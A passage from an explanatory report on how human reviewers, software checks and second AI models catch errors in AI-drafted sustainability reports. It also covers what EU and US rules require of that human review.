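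Disagreement between people also limits what a test of AI can show, because when a model disagrees with a human coder, either may be wrong. ONS Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI*, for example, evaluates the UK system by how often it agrees with human coders. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that the people who labelled products in an earlier UK project on clothing prices were consistent only 88.8% of the time.

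### What a second reviewer adds

If each of two reviewers misses 30% of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But their misses are usually related to some degree, because some errors are hard for everyone. The general formula is:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means both reviewers miss exactly the same errors. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%.

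| Correlation between misses | Errors both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

When the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, adding the second reviewer catches only half as many extra errors as it would if their misses were unrelated.

The emissions experiment suggests that a positive correlation between reviewers' misses is normal. Its participants missed 18% of altered digits and 69% of rule errors. If two such reviewers checked a draft with 50 errors of each kind, without influencing each other, about 25 of the 100 errors would get past both of them. If their misses were unrelated and their average miss rate were the same, about 19 would. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26, which arises only because rule errors are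 harder to spot than altered digits.

Showing both reviewers the same AI answer can make their errors even more correlated, as may have happened in the LMU and Bundesbank emissions project. Reviewers who produce their own answers may make different errors, and then someone can notice the mismatch. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect for emissions figures.

Some errors remain even when reviewers answer independently. Lyberg gives the example of a coding rule with an exception further down the page. Two careless coders who stop reading early will agree with each other and overrule a careful colleague. In one series of tests he cites, the majority code was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. Harris reports that death certificate codes were right 98.5% of the time when all three coders agreed, but slightly less than 80% of the time when only two did.

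An AI second coder may also make mistakes similar to the first coder's. *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* found that human coders and statistical models tend to make similar mistakes. The models in that study were less accurate than people, so the overlap between people's mistakes and those of current language models could be larger or smaller.

A second reviewer also produces more needless queries. If two reviewers each independently reject 10% of the correct figures, they will reject 19% between them. In a report with 950 correct figures, needless queries would rise from 95 to about 180. A company that investigates only when both reviewers object would avoid most of these queries, but would lose most of the benefit of the second check.

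### Warnings about AI error

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether a warning makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Participants played the role of doctors and classified pictures of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants had practised the task first and could have seen the right answer for themselves.

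In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told how accurate the system was. The other two had 198 and 243 participants, recruited online, and used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The last column shows errors on pictures with the reverse mix of colours, where the AI was right.

| Experiment | What participants read or received | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar pictures where the AI was right |
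|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 5% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 6% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | No AI suggestions | 4% | 13% (no AI) |

The warnings clearly helped in the first two experiments, but the small difference in the third could easily be chance. Experiments 2 and 3 used the same warning, so their results can be combined. The error rate, weighted by number of participants, was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. If the result carried over to a report with 50 wrong figures, reviewers would miss 12 errors instead of 16.

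Vicente and Matute found that telling people about the 20% error rate was better than telling them nothing. They also conclude that organisations should emphasise the risk of error more than accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker because the advantage of "20% wrong" over "80% correct" was not statistically significant.

There is little sign that warnings made people reject good advice. On pictures where the AI was right, error rates differed by at most two percentage points between the groups that had AI. This is encouraging, because a warning that only made people more suspicious would have increased both the errors they caught and their needless objections.

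Even with a warning, participants in the third experiment made eight times as many errors as people who worked alone on the type of picture the AI got wrong. The AI helped with the reverse mix, on which people working alone made more errors, but this gain was smaller than the loss. After the researchers switched the AI off, unwarned participants still got 24% of the 60/40 pictures wrong, while warned participants got 15% wrong and people who had never had AI got 6% wrong. Some participants had apparently learned the AI's mistake. In a reporting team, a junior employee who approves Germany-only figures for months might similarly come to think that such figures are normal.

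Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from following its wrong advice. The students who received no accuracy information guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier research by Vered and colleagues, in which people kept following wrong advice after a warning.

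A warning costs almost nothing to add, so a company has little reason not to use one. A warning that targets the typical mistake, such as "check that the figure covers the whole company", might help more, but the experiments didn't test this. They also lasted about 15 minutes, and reviewers who see the same message every day for a year may stop reading it.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

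A company can apply the idea of independent verification with only one reviewer. The reviewer reads the source and enters a figure before the software shows the AI's answer. The reviewer moves on if the two match, and otherwise looks again and decides.

BLS planned to test this order directly. *Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2015) describes an online experiment in which participants would choose job titles for 24 fictional injury cases. Some would see the computer's suggestions before choosing, others would see them afterwards and could change their answer, and a control group would see none. The plan also varied whether participants read that the program "may make mistakes" or that it was highly accurate. The document does not report results.

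Her questions raise two risks of answering first. People may stick to their choice even if the computer is right, or they may lose confidence in a right answer and switch to the computer's wrong one. Some radiology trainees followed a wrong AI estimate after classifying the image correctly, which suggests that the second risk is real. Answering first could therefore reduce undercorrection without eliminating it, and might increase overcorrection.

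The indirect evidence is still fairly strong. The experts on causes of death reported more errors when they hadn't seen earlier codes, and in Vicente and Matute's third experiment people did far better on the kind of case the AI handled badly when they had no suggestions. Breast-screening readers working without the AI also found more of the cancers it had missed. But all of these results compare seeing an answer with not seeing one, so none shows what people do when an AI answer appears after they have given their own.

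The main drawback of having reviewers find and enter each figure independently is the time it takes. Participants in the emissions experiment took about 48 seconds to judge each scored figure, so checking 1,000 figures at that pace would take 13 hours. If independent entry took two minutes per figure, the total would be 33 hours, and the company would lose much of the time that AI had saved. It could use the slower method for only the 100 most important figures, those that affect a payment or a public target or depend on a difficult definition. The total would then be about 15 hours.

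For prose, the reviewer could list what a section should contain before opening the draft. This is only a recommendation, but it should help the reviewer notice omissions. When the Australian Bureau of Statistics had ChatGPT list the tasks in each occupation, about 31% of the listed tasks didn't belong, and about 31% of the tasks that did belong were missing (69% precision and recall), according to Australian Treasury (2024). In one test, two thirds of the bureau's analysts failed to tell AI descriptions from those written by their colleagues.

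### Separating judgement from correction

Beck and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, having one group judge the figures and another correct them. This would probably find slightly more errors than requiring everyone to type corrections. The second group would have a lot to do, though, because at the rates in the experiment the first group would send on about 350 of 1,000 figures, of which only about 33 would be wrong. A single confusing table inflated the number sent on, so a real company would probably see fewer correct figures flagged. The second group would still need to be able to conclude that a flagged figure was right. If they only receive figures labelled "incorrect", they may feel obliged to change something. Mixing in some figures that passed and hiding the first group's verdicts would be safer, and would also reveal some of the errors the first group had missed.

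### Planted errors with feedback

An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known ones. For example, a manager puts 20 known mistakes into a draft of 1,000 figures and counts how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 14 of them, the estimated undercorrection rate is 30%. If the reviewer also finds 35 real errors, the draft probably contained about 50, about 15 of which remain.

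The estimate is reliable only if the planted mistakes resemble those the AI system makes. If the manager swaps digits but the system mostly makes rule errors, the reviewer will look much better than they are. Twenty mistakes is also a small sample. Finding 14 of them is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 46% and 88%, so a company would need to combine the results of several reviews. It also has to keep a list of the planted errors and confirm that it has removed every one before publication.

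The idea dates back to at least 1959, the year of a conference paper in Harris's bibliography on estimating error rates from "controlled errors". Statistics Sweden used a related method, the "master set", a collection of cases whose correct codes are already known. According to Lyberg, an office can use such a set to decide who is ready for real work, find badly defined categories, and notice if a coder's performance is slipping. In the 1970 census, new coders trained on a master set for two weeks before they started. Lyberg writes that it worked best for teaching, but he gives no comparison with coders who trained without it.

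Planted errors measure how many errors reviewers miss, and with feedback they could also help reviewers miss fewer. A reviewer who learns they accepted a figure that covers only Germany will know to check coverage next time, and frequent planted errors might counter the expectation that nothing is wrong. The dependent verifiers who did unusually well in Harris and French's study knew that someone would check their work, which is some reason to expect an effect. However, they had been chosen from the coders with the lowest error rates, and nobody planted errors in their material.

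Reviewers who expect planted errors may also reject more correct figures. A company that tries planted errors should therefore track needless rejections as well as missed errors, and tell reviewers about both. Otherwise the easiest way to score well is to reject anything doubtful.

### Workload limits and rotation

The case for limiting workloads rests mostly on common sense and a few indirect findings. The fastest quarter of participants in the emissions experiment made more mistakes, but slowing down from a normal pace didn't clearly help. A limit on figures per hour might therefore be useful if it stops people from rushing, but otherwise it might waste money.

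Coders in the 1970 Swedish census made many mistakes even on easy items, and Lyberg suspected that they had too many items to handle at once. The 1975 census had fewer items, and the error rate fell on every item that the census office studied in both years. For occupation, it fell from 13.5% to almost 8%. The office had also merged some confusing categories between the two censuses, so the drop can't be attributed to the smaller workload alone. A reporting team could try the same thing by having each reviewer check one type of figure across all sites, instead of every figure from one site.

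Rotation means giving a draft to a different reviewer from time to time. A new reviewer might question a figure that the previous one approved every year, and comparing their results could show that one of them misses more errors. But the new reviewer may not know about recent changes at the company, such as the sale of a factory, so they might raise more needless queries and overlook some omissions. The studies of statistical coding described here didn't test rotation, so it remains a recommendation. Rotation isn't independent verification if the new reviewer can see what the previous one approved.

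### Choosing and training reviewers

Lyberg argues that more skilled people should prepare the work and less skilled people should check it, which is the reverse of what managers usually arrange. Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 20% of cases, another makes errors in 10%, and a dependent check by either group catches half of the errors. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 10% of the codes will still be wrong, compared with 5% if they swap jobs. Lyberg says that Swedish census planners considered this swap twice, but that managers seemed reluctant to make it.

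His calculation assumes that stronger and weaker coders are equally good at checking, which is doubtful for rule errors because spotting them takes knowledge. Even so, the usual arrangement would leave fewer errors only if the stronger coders caught more than 75% of them, compared with 50% for the weaker coders.

This is an argument for improving AI drafts before spending more on checking them. BLS's autocoder was more accurate than a human process with two reviews. *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey Using Artificial Intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) found that language models could substantially improve the accuracy of occupation and industry codes, which people usually assign. A company could also have its energy manager specify at the start which tables and rows the AI should use, instead of checking the draft at the end. The main risk is that reviewers become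 complacent when the drafts are better.

A test with known answers is more informative for choosing reviewers than their job titles or attitudes to AI. The test should include both right and wrong figures, so that someone who rejects everything doesn't pass. The errors should include rule errors as well as altered digits.

Training probably helps reduce rule errors, but the emissions experiment didn't test it beyond brief instructions and two worked examples. Swedish experience suggests that unclear rules may be a bigger problem than untrained people. In a study of Sweden's labour force survey, only about 24% of the errors in industry codes were entirely the coder's fault. Most came from the classification itself or from the aids that coders used with it. Statistics Sweden responded by clarifying its instructions. For the 1975 census, it had also merged categories that people couldn't reliably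 distinguish using the answers, such as chemists and physicists.

A reporting team can't merge the two Scope 2 methods, but it can specify which one it wants by asking its AI system and its reviewers for "market-based Scope 2 emissions for the whole group, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent" instead of "Scope 2 emissions". The fuller request takes a few minutes to write and gives the reviewer specific conditions to check against the table.

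## Which checks can software make for the reviewer?

Before a reviewer opens an AI draft, ordinary software can compare its figures with the source, check its totals and test its links. These checks take few resources and stay reliable however many figures there are. However, someone has to define in advance what counts as correct, which is easy for a sum but hard for a reporting rule.

### One figure, four checks

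Take the company whose Scope 1 emissions fell from 13,150 tonnes in 2024 to 12,480 tonnes in 2025. Software could run four checks on the 2025 figure in the draft:

- search for the number in the source
- compare the draft's year and unit with the headings in the source table
- flag any change of more than 20% since last year's report
- compare the figure with the company's own records, such as a database of fuel bills

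The table shows how five wrong figures would fare. The last is a subtotal that leaves out buildings the company leases but should count.

| Wrong figure in the draft | Search of the source | Year and unit | Change since last year | Company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,840 tonnes (swapped digits) | Caught | No matching cell | Passes (−2%) | Caught |
| 13,150 tonnes (2024 figure) | Passes | Caught | Passes (0%) | Caught |
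| 12,480 kilograms | Passes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 7,200 tonnes (Germany only) | Passes | Passes | Caught (−45%) | Caught if the records cover the whole group |
| 12,100 tonnes (no leased buildings) | Passes | Passes | Passes (−8%) | Caught if the records include leased buildings |

The last two are rule errors. The first two checks miss them because both numbers are in the source, with the right year and unit. The comparison with last year catches the German figure only because the drop is so large, and it would miss the error if last year's report had also covered only Germany. The company's records help only if whoever wrote the database query applied the rule correctly. A query that leaves out leased buildings will return 12,100 and appear to confirm the mistake.

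A threshold strict enough to catch 12,840 would have to flag changes of about 2%, so it would also flag the correct figure. Last year's figure may also have changed since publication. The dataset behind *Scope3Trace*, the system that links extracted figures to their evidence, includes 36 cases in which a company reported emissions for the same year more than once. The figures differed in all 36, by a median of 19%.

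Sum checks also need some tolerance. In the dataset's record for the energy company Enel, the seven Scope 3 categories for 2024 add up to 46,259,090 tonnes, while the stated total is 46,259,089, a difference that rounding would explain. A sum check would catch a miscopied category, unless the AI had calculated the total from the wrong value. It would also miss a category that was missing from both the list and the total.

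Some checks should only flag a figure for the reviewer, because rejecting it automatically could replace a correct number with a wrong one. For example, one of the dataset's consistency rules is that market-based Scope 2 emissions are typically no higher than location-based ones, but Enel's are 56% higher. That can be correct, because power bought without certificates may be counted at the emission rate of the grid power left after other customers have claimed the clean power.

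### Whether a cited source exists

Software can also check whether cited web addresses work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the addresses cited by ten AI systems had probably never existed. The paper's free program, urlhealth, requests each page and, if it is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If there is no copy, the AI probably invented the address, although the archive doesn't hold every real page.

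The researchers let three AI models use the program to correct their own answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 5–16%, depending on the model, to under 1%. Another 10–20% of addresses remained unclassified, partly because some sites have paywalls or block automated visitors. In a sample of these, most led to real pages, so a reviewer should open such links before deleting them.

This check would have flagged ENISA's dead links but missed the Canadian link, which led to the wrong article. For references without links, software can search a database for the title. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented citations, used this method and warns that it can miss fakes that closely resemble real papers and flag genuine works that databases index poorly.

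A real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 commercial models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% led to a relevant page, but the source supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. An AI judge did the scoring and counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so the support figures may be too low, but the gap is large enough that a reviewer shouldn't take a working link as proof that the source supports the claim.

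### Extraction tied to evidence

Scope3Trace divides the work between a language model and fixed rules. The model finds the pages with emissions data and interprets the tables. The rules read the numbers, convert units, assign Scope 3 categories and confirm that each value appears in the source text. Every figure comes with a page number and an excerpt.

The researchers tested the system on 200 reports from 180 organisations and compared its output with values that people had extracted by hand. The category score below (F1) combines the share of extracted values that were right with the share of true values that the system found. Exact match is a stricter measure, and the full system's score of 96% corresponds to errors in eight of the 200 reports.

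| Setup (all using GPT-4o) | Scope 3 category score | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| One request with the whole PDF | 0.79 | 72% |
| Scope3Trace without table reconstruction | 0.82 | 75% |
| Scope3Trace without the evidence check | 0.84 | 78% |
| Full Scope3Trace | 0.97 | 96% |

Five of the eight reports with errors had complicated tables that the system misread, and three were poor scans. Processing a report cost about 39 cents and took 25 seconds. Given only the PDF, a current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, so the rules might now help less.

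A number can appear in the source and still have the wrong label in the record. In the paper's sample record for the Rialto building in Melbourne, 29.417 is given as both the "location-based" and the "market-based" value, but the printed source excerpt shows 2,735 for "location-based" and 29.417 for "market-based". The excerpt is abridged, so the omitted text may explain the difference. A check that only looked for 29.417 in the source would pass both values, but a reviewer who opened the page could see whether either was wrong.

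Rule errors can get through too. Enel's record lists its reporting boundary, which determines which operations count, as "Operational Control (Assumed)". The test on 200 reports didn't score this field. It also measured only the system's output, so it doesn't show whether reviewers find more errors when they have the excerpts.

### Matching disclosures to a standard

Software can find omissions only if it has a list of what the report should contain. *EulerESG* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the SASB standards, which specify what companies in each industry should disclose. For each item, EulerESG searches the report by keyword and by meaning, then gives the five best-matching passages to a language model. The model classifies the item as fully, partly or not disclosed, and extracts any figure. The reviewer sees the results in a table next to the PDF.

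The researchers tested five language models on four reports, one each from BMW, Dell, Macquarie and Procter & Gamble, and compared each report with the standards for three industries. The models' average accuracy ranged from 91% to 95%. Accuracy was almost perfect for Macquarie and Procter & Gamble, but only 74% to 84% for BMW. One model got half of the items in the car industry's standard wrong.

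Four reports are a small sample, and some of the perfect scores may have been easy to get. Procter & Gamble's report, for example, was compared with the standard for e-commerce. If the report contained little of the information that standard covers, a system could score well by answering "not disclosed" most of the time. The paper doesn't report how many of the correct answers were "not disclosed".

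EulerESG could still help with omissions, because a row marked "not disclosed" gives the reviewer something to investigate. But EulerESG can't detect that a company's total leaves out a plant bought in March, because the standard requires a total and the report contains one.

### Do links and explanations help people find errors?

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 members of the public check 15 AI answers to questions about three science articles, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third group had an AI explanation.

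The researchers published each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. With 30% of the answers wrong, the catch rate follows from these two numbers:

share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − share accepted + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

| What participants saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 |
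| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 |

Overall accuracy was similar across the groups, at 81% to 86%, because the explanation group rarely rejected a right answer. If reviewers caught errors at the same rates in a report with 50 wrong figures out of 1,000, they would miss about 13 when given the full article, 10 when given passages and 30 when given explanations.

The result for explanations is close to a worst case because the researchers told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants thought a different AI was checking whether the answers were correct. An AI that was free to disagree would probably have misled fewer people.

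Passages seem to work well for simple facts. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people were more accurate with the full text than with explanations, and perhaps more accurate than with passages. A link in reporting software should therefore open the relevant cell within the full document, so that the reviewer can also see the column heading and any footnotes.

Sources can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology doctors answered questions, then saw an AI answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. This is encouraging for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's figure.

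The exceptions were cases where the AI was wrong but a citation seemed to support it. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so some may have read a source generously because they already found the AI's answer persuasive. The same could happen with a rule error in reporting, because a link to the German column would show the reviewer that 7,200 is there.

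Written explanations did little to help educators in *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They saw AI suggestions, which were right 80% of the time, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted text, or both.

| Measure | Suggestion alone | Suggestion with written reasons |
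|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tutors | 70% | 73% |
| Accuracy, online participants | 74% | 75% |
| Seconds per item, tutors | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| Seconds per item, online participants | 6.9 | 11.9 |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong, tutors | 66% | 75% |
| Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong, online participants | 76% | 80% |

Neither written reasons nor highlighting had a significant effect on accuracy, and both took extra time. Written reasons made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Highlighting had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions. The items the AI got wrong were also hard for people, who misjudged more than half of them without any suggestion.

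*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations increased agreement with AI whether or not the AI was right. A company choosing between links to the source and generated explanations should therefore pay for the links first.

### Confidence flags and the figures without one

Software can send doubtful figures to an expert and leave the rest to the preparer. The main objection is that people will stop checking figures the software hasn't flagged. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one of eight interviewees took high confidence to mean that the AI had already "double-checked", and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

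In the same project, 5,151 people each rated one chatbot answer. Confidence labels and source cues had only small effects on how much they trusted the answer and how accurate they thought it was. But the experiment didn't test whether people missed more errors in answers without a warning. The closest evidence is the mammography experiment, in which readers found fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain text made people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

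Whether flags help depends on how carefully the preparer still checks the unflagged figures. In an invented example, a draft has 50 wrong figures, and a preparer who catches 67% of them leaves about 17. Suppose software instead flags 35 of the 50 for an expert, who misses 7. If the preparer still catches 67% of the 15 unflagged errors, 5 of those remain, for a total of 12. If the preparer relaxes and catches only 20%, 12 remain and the total is 19, which is worse than with no flags. In this example, flags reduce the total only if the preparer catches more than about 37% of the unflagged errors.

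A company can guard against this by also sending the expert some unflagged figures, without showing which figures the software flagged. The expert then can't treat a missing flag as reassurance, and the errors found in the unflagged figures show how many the preparer is missing. Basing flags on failed checks as well as the AI's confidence would also help. An AI system may assign high confidence to 7,200 because it copied the number correctly, but a 45% drop since last year gives the reviewer a visible reason to doubt it.

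### A second AI model as checker

Like a second human reviewer, a second model adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measure this by the share of the better model's errors that a disagreement would expose:

share exposed = 1 − (false claims both accept ÷ false claims the better model accepts)

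Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and another accepts 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims, and their disagreements reveal 90% of the false claims that the better model accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found for the answers of 15 open models, both accept the same 2.1%, and their disagreements reveal only 57% of the false claims that the better model accepts.

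Choosing models from different developers may help less than expected. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Better models don't necessarily solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer.

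*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also couldn't confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited, and excluded one set.

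Sending only uncertain cases to the second model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI system that grade work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the other system's confident errors.

A second model can also introduce errors if it can change figures. Scope3Trace reports an exact-match rate of only 48% to 59% when several AI agents discussed the extraction freely, compared with 72% for a single request. The agents repeatedly overwrote correct values. In the final system, the checking agent can flag a value and send it back but can't change it.

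Software can expose some mistakes that models share by asking each model the same question in opposite forms. If a model says yes both to "Does 7,200 tonnes cover the whole company?" and to "Does it cover only part of the company?", at least one answer must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used this method to find errors that two models shared, without an answer key. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had marked as true, depending on the dataset. The method can't catch the rest, because a model's answers don't conflict if it consistently treats the German figure as the group total.

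For rule errors, the second model may be more useful if it has a different task from the first. A model that sees the same table and the same vague request will probably choose the same figure. The second model could instead list the sites that the figure covers, and software could find any missing sites by comparing the list with the company's register of plants and leased buildings. Nobody seems to have tested this on emissions figures, and it would work only if the source named the sites and the register was complete.

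## What do laws and assurance standards require of human review?

The organisation that publishes or files a document is responsible for any errors in it, even if an AI system wrote it. The rules differ more in what they require of the reviewer. Most require a person to be involved and some require that person to be competent, but hardly any require evidence that the person catches errors.

| Document | Who answers for an error | Does AI use change that? |
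|---|---|---|
| Sustainability report in the EU | The company and, collectively, its directors | No |
| Drug submission in the United States | The company that submits it | No |
| US environmental impact statement | The lead federal agency, even if the developer drafted the statement | No |

An organisation may be able to recover money from whoever supplied the faulty work, as Australia's government did when Deloitte refunded part of its fee, but the organisation still has to answer to its regulator.

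### Sustainability reports in the EU

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to publish a sustainability report and have an independent practitioner examine it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limits this requirement to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees on average, for financial years starting in 2027 or later. Countries may also exempt companies that will no longer be covered from reporting on 2025 and 2026. The changes took effect in March 2026, and countries have a year from then to put them into national law, according to Accountancy Europe (2026).

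A company's board members are collectively responsible for ensuring that the report meets the directive's requirements. EU law guarantees only that directors can be liable to the company. An investor who relied on a false emissions figure must base any claim on national law.

The directive has no separate rules for figures that AI extracted. A director therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, but the company has no specific duty to have someone compare each figure with its source.

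Some of the recent changes affect what counts as an error. A parent company that buys another company during the year may now leave it out of that year's sustainability report, though the parent must mention significant events at the acquired company. If the missing plant in the earlier example belonged to a newly acquired company, the omission could be lawful. The reviewer would have to find out whether the parent chose to leave the plant out or it was left out of the AI draft by mistake.

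The European Commission has also adopted revised reporting standards, which aim to have fewer data points and favour numbers over narrative. The Luxembourg law firm Arendt notes in *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* that no mapping between the old and new data points has been published. An AI system that rolls last year's report forward could put a figure under a definition that has changed, and the reviewer has no official list to check it against.

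### What limited assurance tests

The directive requires only "limited" assurance. The EU had planned to consider "reasonable" assurance, the level of a financial audit, but the European Parliament and Council dropped this plan to avoid raising companies' costs.

For both limited and reasonable assurance, the practitioner learns how the company produces its figures and identifies where a material misstatement (an error large enough to affect readers' decisions) is likely. For limited assurance, the practitioner then relies mainly on questioning staff and on comparisons, such as this year's emissions with last year's. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does more testing of the company's controls and traces more figures to bills and meters.

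The practitioner's conclusion also depends on the level of assurance. With limited assurance, the practitioner states that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong, while with reasonable assurance they state that it is right in all material respects.

ISSA 5000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for sustainability reports, covers both levels of assurance. The board published it in November 2024, and it applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company that reports by calendar year, it first applies to the 2027 report, unless the practitioner adopts the standard early. An AI extraction tool is part of how a company produces its figures, so the practitioner should ask about it. But ISSA 5000 doesn't require a test of how many errors the company's reviewers catch.

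EU law doesn't make ISSA 5000 compulsory. The Commission has to adopt its own standard for limited assurance by 1 July 2027; the original deadline was October 2026. Until then, countries may apply national standards, according to Better Regulation's *Article 26a Assurance standards for sustainability reporting*.

Limited assurance can miss a wrong figure in several ways. For the company whose Scope 1 emissions fell from 13,150 tonnes to 12,480, suppose the practitioner treats errors above 5% as material and asks about any change of more than 20% since last year.

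| Figure in the report | Size of the error | Apparent change since last year | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,840 tonnes (swapped digits) | +2.9% | −2.4% | Too small to be material |
| 13,150 tonnes (last year's figure) | +5.4% | 0% | Material, but the comparison raises no question |
| 7,200 tonnes (Germany only) | −42.3% | −45.2% | The practitioner asks why |

An alert practitioner might wonder why emissions hadn't changed by a single tonne. Tracing the figures to fuel bills would expose all three errors, but only if the practitioner selected those figures. If 10 of a report's 1,000 figures are wrong and the practitioner traces 25 at random, they have a 78% chance of missing all 10. But practitioners usually concentrate on the largest and riskiest figures, so total Scope 1 emissions would get more attention than a small site's water use.

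A clean conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the company's own reviewers are doing their job. The directive also sets competence rules for the assurer but not for those reviewers, and the 2026 changes relaxed these rules. An audit firm now has to designate only one key sustainability partner who meets the approval requirements.

Ghani, an accounting manager writing in a magazine of the accountants' body ACCA, argues that traditional reviews are designed to catch human errors, not AI errors. His argument is convincing for invented references, which few reviewers had reason to expect, but less so for figures, because his own examples of human error include extracting data incorrectly. His proposals include having reviewers check sources by hand and companies tag AI-generated information. Tags would also help assurers trace more of the figures that AI had extracted.

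### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

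Using AI to draft a sustainability report almost certainly falls outside these rules. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and a list of uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and corporate reporting isn't on the list. An AI system that copies the number of employees into a report isn't high-risk, although one that ranks job applicants is.

A company could still follow Article 14 voluntarily, although Vicente and Matute's experiments suggest that warning people about AI errors offers only limited protection. The Act requires oversight to be effective but does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

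The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This check resembles the one by two non-experts in the LMU and Bundesbank emissions project and has the same weakness, because both people start from the system's answer.

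Article 50 is more likely to affect reports. It requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission has issued guidelines on these transparency duties, with examples of exceptions, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*.

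It is debatable whether Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers a company's climate disclosure. If it does, the company doesn't have to label the text as AI-generated once a person has reviewed it, even if the reviewer missed most of the errors.

### Drug submissions

A company applying to sell a drug in the United States signs an FDA form certifying that it has reviewed the data and that they are true to the best of the signer's knowledge. The company doesn't have to describe on the form how it did the review. Only a wilfully false statement is a crime, but the FDA can also question or reject an application because of an honest mistake.

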